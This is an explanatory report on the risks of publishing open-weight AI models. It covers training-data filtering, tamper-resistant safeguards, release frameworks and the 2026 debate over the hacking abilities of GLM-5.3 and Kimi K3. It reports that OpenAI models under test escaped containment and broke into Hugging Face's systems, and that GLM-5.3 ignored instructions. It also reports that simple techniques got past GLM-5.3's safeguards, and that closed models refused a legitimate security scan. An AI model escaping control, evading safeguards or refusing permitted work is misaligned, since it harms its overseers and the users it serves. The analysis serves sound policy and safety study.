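Filtering fails when someone gives the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given a summary of the relevant paper. A person who already has the right paper may gain little from such a model. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and models trained on the subject may have the same advantage over filtered ones. Nobody had tested this on large models.

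Filtering also does little to prevent behaviour that requires no special knowledge. A model can produce abuse or agree to a harmful request without knowing any virology. Filtering would therefore not have helped much with a model like GPT-4chan, which was harmful because of the way it wrote.

OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering gpt-oss's training data. It removed hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in the same way. This may not conflict with the *Deep Ignorance* results, because halving the text leaves plenty to learn from, while the *Deep Ignorance* filter removed nearly everything it could find. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also much weaker than gpt-oss, and a more capable model might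 work out more from the text that remains.

Supporters of unconditional release can accept removing dangerous text from the training data more easily than most safeguards, because the developer still publishes everything it has made to everyone and forbids no use. The developer has only chosen not to teach the model something, much as Stallman accepts that a programmer may choose not to write a feature. If the developer published its complete training code, others could put the dangerous text back and repeat the training, but only if they could pay for it.

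### Training that resists later changes

Many developers would prefer a safeguard they could add to a finished model, because filtering the training data means training from scratch. Researchers have tried to make a model forget a subject, or to train it so that later attempts to restore dangerous abilities fail. These methods aim to protect against deliberate tampering and accidents, since fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safeguards.

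Defences against hostile training haven't worked well so far. Teams that invent a defence often report that it survives thousands of examples of such training. According to Casper and colleagues, the best of these defences fail after several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The sturdier ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The defences probably fail partly because they hide knowledge without erasing it.

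*Circuit breaking*, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, can complement the filtering of training data. In tests by O'Brien's team, it stopped models from using dangerous information that someone supplied, which filtering couldn't do, but ordinary further training soon undid it. When the researchers combined further training with supplied information, none of their defences worked, even when used together. They also taught a model false facts about biological threats, but this often increased its scores on questions about the real facts.

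Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make that expensive. A developer therefore has to say whom a safeguard is meant to stop. A barrier that costs $10,000 to overcome would deter most amateurs but not a government. One skilled person could also remove it for everybody else, as with the deepfake project's filters.

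### Modules that a developer can remove

With filtering, a developer that wants one version of a model with virology for approved laboratories and another without it for the public has to train each separately, which is wasteful. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes an attempt to get both from a single training run. Eight of the eleven researchers work at the company AE Studio, two are at Anthropic and one is independent.

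Researchers added a small module to a model for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers, for example, always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the shared part of the model. Deleting the module afterwards removed much of the model's knowledge of virology. The team did the same for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. With four modules, a developer can make sixteen versions of the model by choosing which modules to keep.

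Roland and colleagues compared each version with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on virology means that the version predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Part of that score reflects general ability in English, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The aim is a score near 1 on subjects the developer keeps and a low score on the rest.

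In a first trial on children's stories sorted by topic, the modular model scored 0.95 on topics it kept, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. Its score on one deleted topic fell to 0.61. In a trial on scientific text, the researchers labelled only half of the training data, so filtering missed a lot of sensitive text. The filtered model's score on the forbidden subjects rose to 0.85, while the modular model scored 0.60. The researchers suspect that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. Real training data is never perfectly labelled, so this could become the method's main advantage.

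The method reduced the models' general ability only slightly, and it removed subjects more thoroughly as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But 5 billion is small by 2026 standards, and the team ran the experiment only once at the largest sizes. It tested whether an attacker could restore a deleted subject with about half a million tokens of further training, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien's team used, so there is much less evidence that the removal would last. The researchers also do not know what happens when a developer later trains such a model to follow instructions. The method may be unable to separate overlapping skills, such as finding a security flaw to fix it and finding one to exploit it.

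A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and sell supervised access to the complete model. This would suit a company that already keeps its best model closed, but it would not satisfy people like Howard, who object to a few companies having a more complete model than everyone else.

### Rules for deciding

Tests and safeguards can't settle whether a model's weights should be published until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for firm evidence.

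Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access under which most models would remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but still had clear scientific value, the developer would approve researchers individually, as medical databases like the UK Biobank do before sharing patients' data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any tier. The proposal leaves the thresholds open, but public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would help set them.

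The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai published in November 2026, goes further into the decision itself. An assessor considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once someone has altered it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The release then falls into one of three zones:

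| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and hosting sites | Opens the model in stages, approves downloaders, or offers hosted access while it decides |
| Red | The model crosses a line that marks unacceptable harm | Suspends the release and reassesses |

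Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't add protection later. They leave out the danger of AI escaping human control, saying there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that danger.

The yellow zone is the least secure of the three, because a gated download can leak, as LLaMA did.

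Casper and colleagues recommend opening models in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, so that developers can see unexpected uses and improve their safeguards before they lose control of them. They also discuss partial release, such as keeping part of a model on the developer's servers while the rest runs on the user's machine. This makes the model slower, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the part on the server if it is small. Encrypted models, which users can run only with the developer's help, so far work only when they are far smaller than useful language models.

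Releasing a model in stages helps only if something improves between stages, such as the safeguards, society's defences or the developer's knowledge of what people try to do with the model. People may also behave better when they know a company is watching than they would with a private copy.

### Taking gpt-oss through the three zones

OpenAI published gpt-oss fifteen months before the framework appeared, but its study contains enough to work through the biological risk.

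The assessor starts with a threat, in this case a novice who wants to create a known biological agent. A novice could not have altered gpt-oss as OpenAI's researchers did, but wouldn't need to, because a skilled team could do it once and put the result online. The test should therefore combine the strongest likely attacker, who alters the model, with the weakest likely user, who downloads it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends describing such people in advance by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. This would make it harder for a developer to choose a weak attacker after seeing the results. Medical researchers register their plans before a trial for a similar reason.

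In testing, the altered model scored below o3 on nearly every biology measure, and o3 was below OpenAI's danger level. The altered model was worse than experts at correcting laboratory procedures, a task a novice would badly need help with. It was somewhat better than the open-weight models people could already download.

The assessor then has to consider society's defences. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile vaccines. But Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well such measures work against harms that involve AI, so the assessor largely has to guess.

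On these facts the green zone seems right, and OpenAI's decision to publish was defensible. A stricter assessor could point to the model's clear lead on the test of laboratory procedures and choose yellow, which might have meant several months of hosted access before the weights were published. The framework allows either rating because it has no formula for combining the four considerations and relies on the assessor's overall judgement.

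A more capable model would have made the choice easier. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology and released it with extra safeguards. If altered gpt-oss had been as capable, those safeguards would have been useless, because anyone with the weights could have run the model without them. The model would have belonged in the red zone, or at best in the yellow zone with hosted access only.

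### What developers disclose

OpenAI's study was an exception. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten popular language model families, each released by a different organisation in 2025 and chosen by Hugging Face downloads as of that October. They recorded which safeguards the developers mentioned but did not judge the quality of those safeguards.

| Safeguard or precaution | Developers that mention it, out of ten |
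|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training that resists tampering | 0 |
| Tests of deliberately altered versions | 1 (OpenAI) |
| Release in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and altered versions | 0 |

Even the six that mentioned training data often gave little detail. Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences about it, while IBM wrote a section. Some of the six were describing data for later safety training, which is easier to undo than filtering at the start. DeepSeek's report on R1 mentioned none of the five. Of the reports on image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes, only those on Flux and Alibaba's Wan mentioned choosing data for safety.

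A developer may have taken precautions without reporting them, and some of these methods barely work yet, so a lack of published information doesn't prove neglect. But outsiders can't tell a careful developer from a careless one if neither publishes anything. The count is also more than a year old. Z.ai, whose GLM-4.5 is among the ten, later held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while security partners examined the model.

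### Who can pay, and who judges

Most developers cannot run tests on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI imagined an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing, which is half a percent of the cost of a $200 million model but half the cost of a $2 million one. Its researchers also needed biologists and access to a stronger model. If every developer had to do the same, universities and volunteer groups might stop publishing weights, leaving only the companies that supporters of openness already consider too powerful.

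Concordia AI and Z.ai partly answer this objection by asking for only light checks on models well below the frontier, which include nearly all the models small groups make. It is less clear what to do about people who fine-tune somebody else's model. They can't filter data the original developer has already used, and Hugging Face hosts far more of their models than anybody can examine. Public institutes could pay for tests or share the tools, though Özcan and colleagues warn that the institutes' priorities differ and that not all of them will take on the work.

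The objection that developers judge themselves is harder to answer. OpenAI chose the danger level, the imagined attacker and most of the tests, and then decided whether to release its own product. SecureBio's involvement helped, but SecureBio had no power to stop the release. Other companies have disclosed less. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta released no assessment under its own safety framework when it published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025. Z.ai has an interest in rules its own models can pass, and the framework it co-wrote presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice.

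Once a model's weights are public, any competent laboratory can repeat the worst-case test and check whether the developer understated the danger, which nobody outside the company can do with a closed model. By then the developer cannot withdraw the weights, so the framework recommends giving auditors full access to the model before release.

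## Open models with hacking skills and the dispute of 2026

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026 because it was worried about hacking. The model could find a flaw in a program and, without human help, write an *exploit*, working code that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability eventually and wanted to give defenders a head start. That head start lasted less than half a year, because by early September anyone could download a model that came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

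### GLM-5.2 in June

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The model also cost roughly half as much to run. That month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats".

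Risky Business News agreed with the agencies in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, likewise wanted people to stop focusing on keeping the best models away from attackers. Among the calmer responses, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that human researchers could already find many of the bugs Mythos was finding.

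The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, was less impressed with GLM-5.2 than the security companies were. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. A model scores higher the more control its exploit gains. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI's results don't necessarily conflict with the companies' results, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and GLM-5.2 seems to have been much closer to the best models at finding flaws.

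CAISI also examined GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit.

### Kimi K3 and the letter

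Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The next day China's president, Xi Jinping, said in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recounts. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies it suspected of distilling American models. According to Lawfare, one unnamed source close to the administration, who named no company, said that leading AI companies or their allies lobbied for a ban on open-weight models every few months.

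CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested K3 together and published the results on 23 July, before the weights were due. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) ranked K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked on the target, which is the most serious thing an exploit can do. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

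The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the results show a danger to small, badly protected companies more than to a bank. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Even if the results had been worse, neither government would have had an obvious way to make a Chinese company keep the weights private.

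On 24 July, Jensen Huang of Nvidia led other technology companies in an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The published text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), now lists more than 250 organisations as signatories, including EleutherAI, Mozilla and several cybersecurity companies, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Google and OpenAI first abstained but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic was then the only leading American developer of closed models that had not signed, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described the criticism this drew.

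Much of the letter is about prices, competition and customers' control over their own data, and many of the signatories stand to profit from these. But they also concede the main factual point of the cautious side: "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control." They add that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should not respond to this danger with a ban.

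### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that his company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He admitted that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, but said it would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He also thought the ban irrelevant to his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government might never let anyone outside its army see its most dangerous model.

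So the two documents agree about a ban and about the loss of control. They differ on other questions:

| Question | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Does openness help defenders more than attackers? | Defenders need models as capable as those attackers use | The opposite is at least as likely, and biology worries him most |
| Does outside scrutiny make models safer? | Many researchers can find faults and develop safeguards; closed models can fail unseen | Publishing weights doesn't necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
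| Should capable models face mandatory tests? | They ask for none, and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" | Yes, open and closed alike, with less capable models exempt |

On the first question, Amodei slightly overstates the signatories' claim. He rejects the idea that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", but the signatories wrote only that defenders need comparable models. Their argument still depends on something like the stronger claim. Publishing a model also gives it to attackers, so the defenders' need for it is a reason to publish only if defenders gain more.

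The government tests of 2026 give some support to the signatories' argument about scrutiny. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without having to ask Z.ai for access. To measure what American closed models could do, CAISI used special versions with some safeguards switched off, which outsiders can't get without the developer's help. Open weights therefore let many more people look for faults, but Z.ai could not fix those faults in the copies of GLM-5.2 that people already had.

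The disagreement about tests is probably the most important for policy. Waiting for "demonstrated harms" could mean that evidence against published weights comes too late, a problem the NTIA saw in 2024. Amodei wants to test for dangers in hacking, biology and alignment before release, and he says the results should be used to decide whether open models pose a higher risk.

Supporters of openness have reason to be suspicious of a test that sounds neutral. If a closed model and an open-weight model are equally good at helping somebody make a virus, the closed model's developer can pass by showing that filters on its servers catch such requests. The open model's developer would need safeguards that survive publication, and those are still immature. The same standard would therefore fail open models more often. That may be the right outcome if they really are more dangerous, but someone can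 then oppose a blanket ban on open weights and still favour rules that would stop the most capable open models. Amodei also admits that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could test it in the meantime under controlled conditions. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as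 its reason for a delay.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. In Z.ai's own tests, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78%. On a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat every other model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai meant to train a better finder of flaws and did not intend such a large gain in exploiting them. If so, it is hard to train one skill without improving the other, even though GLM-5.2 was much better at one than the other. The gain also shows how much a well-equipped team can improve an already public model within two months.

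The company said the release would help defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote. "It must also have an open shield." It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the core of the Linux operating system, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. According to Baptista and Chen, it also argued that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have advanced tools that a few closed developers would otherwise control.

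Three days later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI had signed the July letter less than a month earlier. The two positions are compatible, since the signatories admitted that open weights carry real risks.

In two weeks, partners can report the worst problems and some maintainers can fix what a scan turns up, but many users will not have installed the fixes. The delay did even less for the safeguards. Z.ai listed systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and Axios noted that Z.ai admitted it couldn't control what people did with them.

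### Anthropic's report and Lambert's answer

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published a report concluding that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, because it could build complete exploits and had no meaningful safeguards. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but none worked on Claude models with their usual protections. The report also acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help defenders.

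*GLM-5.3*, an October article by Blanco (2026), reports that the GLM-5.3 model built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 tasks from one of Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In another trial, a human expert spent less than an hour guiding GLM-5.3 over a single day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

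These results are strong evidence that skilled users can do damage with the model. The figures on safeguards are weaker evidence, because those tests measured whether the model complied with requests and did not run the code it produced. The comparison with Claude is also partly unfair to Z.ai, because nobody outside Anthropic can test what would remain of Claude's safeguards if its weights were public. Anthropic would answer that it doesn't publish the weights because the safeguards might not survive.

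Nathan Lambert of the Olmo project replied on 6 October. He said that GLM-5.3 had passed the level of ability people associated with Mythos, and that more than a month after its weights became public there was little evidence that anything had changed. Blanco quotes him as suspecting that if Mythos itself had leaked, the world would have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden break. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. He also said that he had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that the true answer would take years to emerge.

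His observation counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it shows little about slower harm, since a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to work out which model they used. Tests also continued to reveal new abilities. In late October the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model. In separate tests, the model had repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

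### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

The open side's favourite example is from July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed-off environment when the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face tried to investigate using leading American models, but those models' safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

*When guardrails go wrong*, by the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng, calls the incident a clear example of how open models help defence. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both later refused to run a security scan of a program for his own team, as he described in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Such refusals are hard to avoid because a request to analyse an attack can look very much like a request to carry one out. A victim with its own copy of a model doesn't have to persuade anyone of its good intentions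 or send records of the break-in to another company. The second advantage must have mattered in this case because the intruder was OpenAI's software.

But the incident supports a weaker conclusion than Ng draws from it. Hugging Face needed a model that would cooperate, and a closed developer can provide one to customers it has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic already let registered organisations use their most capable hacking models, and OpenAI made one of its models more permissive in June. An organisation that hasn't registered before a break-in may not have time to do so during one, and small projects may never qualify. Registered access would still have met much of the need without giving attackers the same model. Hugging Face also managed with GLM-5.2, which was mediocre at building exploits. The incident is therefore a good argument for publishing models like GLM-5.2, but a much weaker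 one for publishing the strongest hacking model a company can make.

The break-in is also embarrassing for advocates of closed models because a closed model did the damage, during a test by its own developer. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't make a model safe. The letter's signatories had already argued that closed models can be breached and misused, or can fail in ways outsiders don't see.

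A closed developer can at least detect misuse and cut the attacker off. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also stresses this advantage.

Lambert fairly replies that most attacks known to have involved AI used closed models, so the power to react has not kept criminals away. But we know about those attacks partly because closed developers keep records and publish reports about the people they catch. Nobody keeps such records for a model on a criminal's own computer. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that open-source AI agents were behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but they had to investigate the attack without a developer's logs. Counting known cases will therefore make closed models look worse than they are, by an amount nobody can yet estimate.

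Software gives defenders some advantages. Developers can scan a program before anyone else sees it, and once they fix a flaw, no attacker can exploit it on a machine that has the fix. But fixes often arrive late. *Open-weight models*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, includes an October experiment with Firefox. Mozilla develops the browser in public, so outsiders can see a security fix, and learn from it where the flaw is, before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into exploits that needed a single click from the victim, for six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Mozilla signed the July letter, and Firefox is now a good test of whether defenders can keep up. Defenders could deliver updates faster or keep fixes private until the update is ready, though keeping fixes private would make the software a little less open.

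### Why biology may be different

Amodei expects attackers to have a much bigger advantage in biology. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using easily obtained materials. He says defence would take years even if everything went well, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use.

The difference lies mostly in how a repair spreads. A programmer writes a fix once, and millions of computers can copy it overnight. With a vaccine, people have to invent it, test it for safety, manufacture it in bulk and inject it into each person, while the virus keeps copying itself. Software defenders can also search their code for every flaw a model can find and remove those flaws in advance, but nobody can redesign the human body to remove its weak points.

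This argument is not settled. Old machines in hospitals and factories may never get software fixes, so the contrast is not absolute. A biological attacker also needs laboratory skill and materials, and governments can control the supply of made-to-order DNA without regulating AI models. Amodei himself presents the danger as a worry for tests to confirm or dismiss. The tests so far provide little evidence either way. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct.

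Still, the argument shows why good news from cybersecurity can't be generalized to other fields. Even if Lambert turns out to be right that the world coped with an open model with the skills of Mythos, this would be evidence only about software, where defenders had months of warning and could use that time.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. They usually give both the same tests, find the earlier closed model with a similar score, and count the months between the two releases.

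UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, each requiring a single hacking skill at a level from beginner to expert, and let them try each task five times. It also had them attempt the 32-step attack on a simulated company network ten times. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on long attacks. UK AISI is less confident in the second figure because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

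In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability in October and found a longer lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3, which CAISI had put about four months behind.

| Who measured | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
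| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking tests combined | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best open models of early 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 imply different levels of ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3 launched in August. Six or seven months before the launch, in January or February, Anthropic's model was Claude Opus 4.6, a much weaker hacker. So if Barry also counts from the launch, his index puts GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's exploit tests put it nearly level. A model specially trained to find and exploit flaws could well score higher on exploits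 than on a broader mix of tasks. Which estimate matters depends on the threat. GLM-5.3 already offers most of what Mythos Preview did to someone who wants a single browser exploit, but probably not to someone who wants a model to run a long attack unaided.

All these figures could be too high or too low. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and a determined attacker would, so the true lag may be shorter. But the comparisons start from the day a closed model is announced, and its developer may have had it for months by then, which would make the lag longer.

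### What a few months are worth

The cautious side, including the NTIA in 2024 and now UK AISI, sees the lag of open models behind closed ones as time to prepare, while many supporters of open models see it as proof that withholding a model achieves only delay.

The two readings agree on the facts, and the value of the delay depends on how people use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders learn of 10,000 flaws on the day a closed model comes out, and that fixes reaching users halve the number remaining every three months. About 4,000 flaws would remain after four months and about 2,000 after seven, so three extra months would halve the number still open to attack. If nobody fixed anything, all 10,000 would remain and the delay would be worthless.

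The same seven-month delay would help much less against a new biological virus if a defence takes several years. Because the length of a useful delay depends on the field, a developer can't work out the right waiting time from hacking scores.

The argument that "withholding only delays" is fairly convincing against Anthropic, because Z.ai published a comparable model within months. Z.ai could use it to defend its own release only if another company was about to publish something as good. In August the best open alternative was Kimi K3, which scored far lower on exploits in Z.ai's own tests. Publishing GLM-5.3 therefore changed what an attacker could download, and the delay is short partly because companies like Z.ai decide to publish.

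The lag may also depend on distillation. Amodei thinks that distilling American models and using smuggled chips keep Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier. If he is right, stopping both would lengthen the lag and make withholding more effective. Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had distilled two American models to make GLM-5.2. But according to Lawfare, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that Kimi K3's performance could not "be explained away by distillation". His doubt deserves some weight because OpenAI would have had good reason to prefer distillation as the explanation.

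### What governments did

The ban that officials discussed in July did not come about. American companies were still adopting Chinese models in November, when the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on the subject. The Record described it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies chose these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. The chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash (which had signed the July letter) and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples.

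The chairmen called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years. They wanted to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them. Their complaint was about who makes the models. Their proposals would allow an American company to publish a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, and would not affect a criminal who downloads GLM-5.3 at home. Amodei's objection to a ban on business use applies here too, although limits on use would reduce dependence on China, which also worried the chairmen.

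On 16 October, China proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover putting a restricted model on computers abroad, but not letting foreigners use one through a website, an app or an API. It therefore treats handing over a model as more serious than selling access to it, much as closed American developers do. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

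The draft is lenient towards open-source releases. It exempts technology already made public through an open-source release or a scientific paper, which is realistic because nobody can recall published weights. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure, though officials could still refuse or delay a licence. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). American supporters of open models often argue that restraint at home is pointless because a Chinese company will publish anyway, but under these rules the company could no longer make that decision alone.
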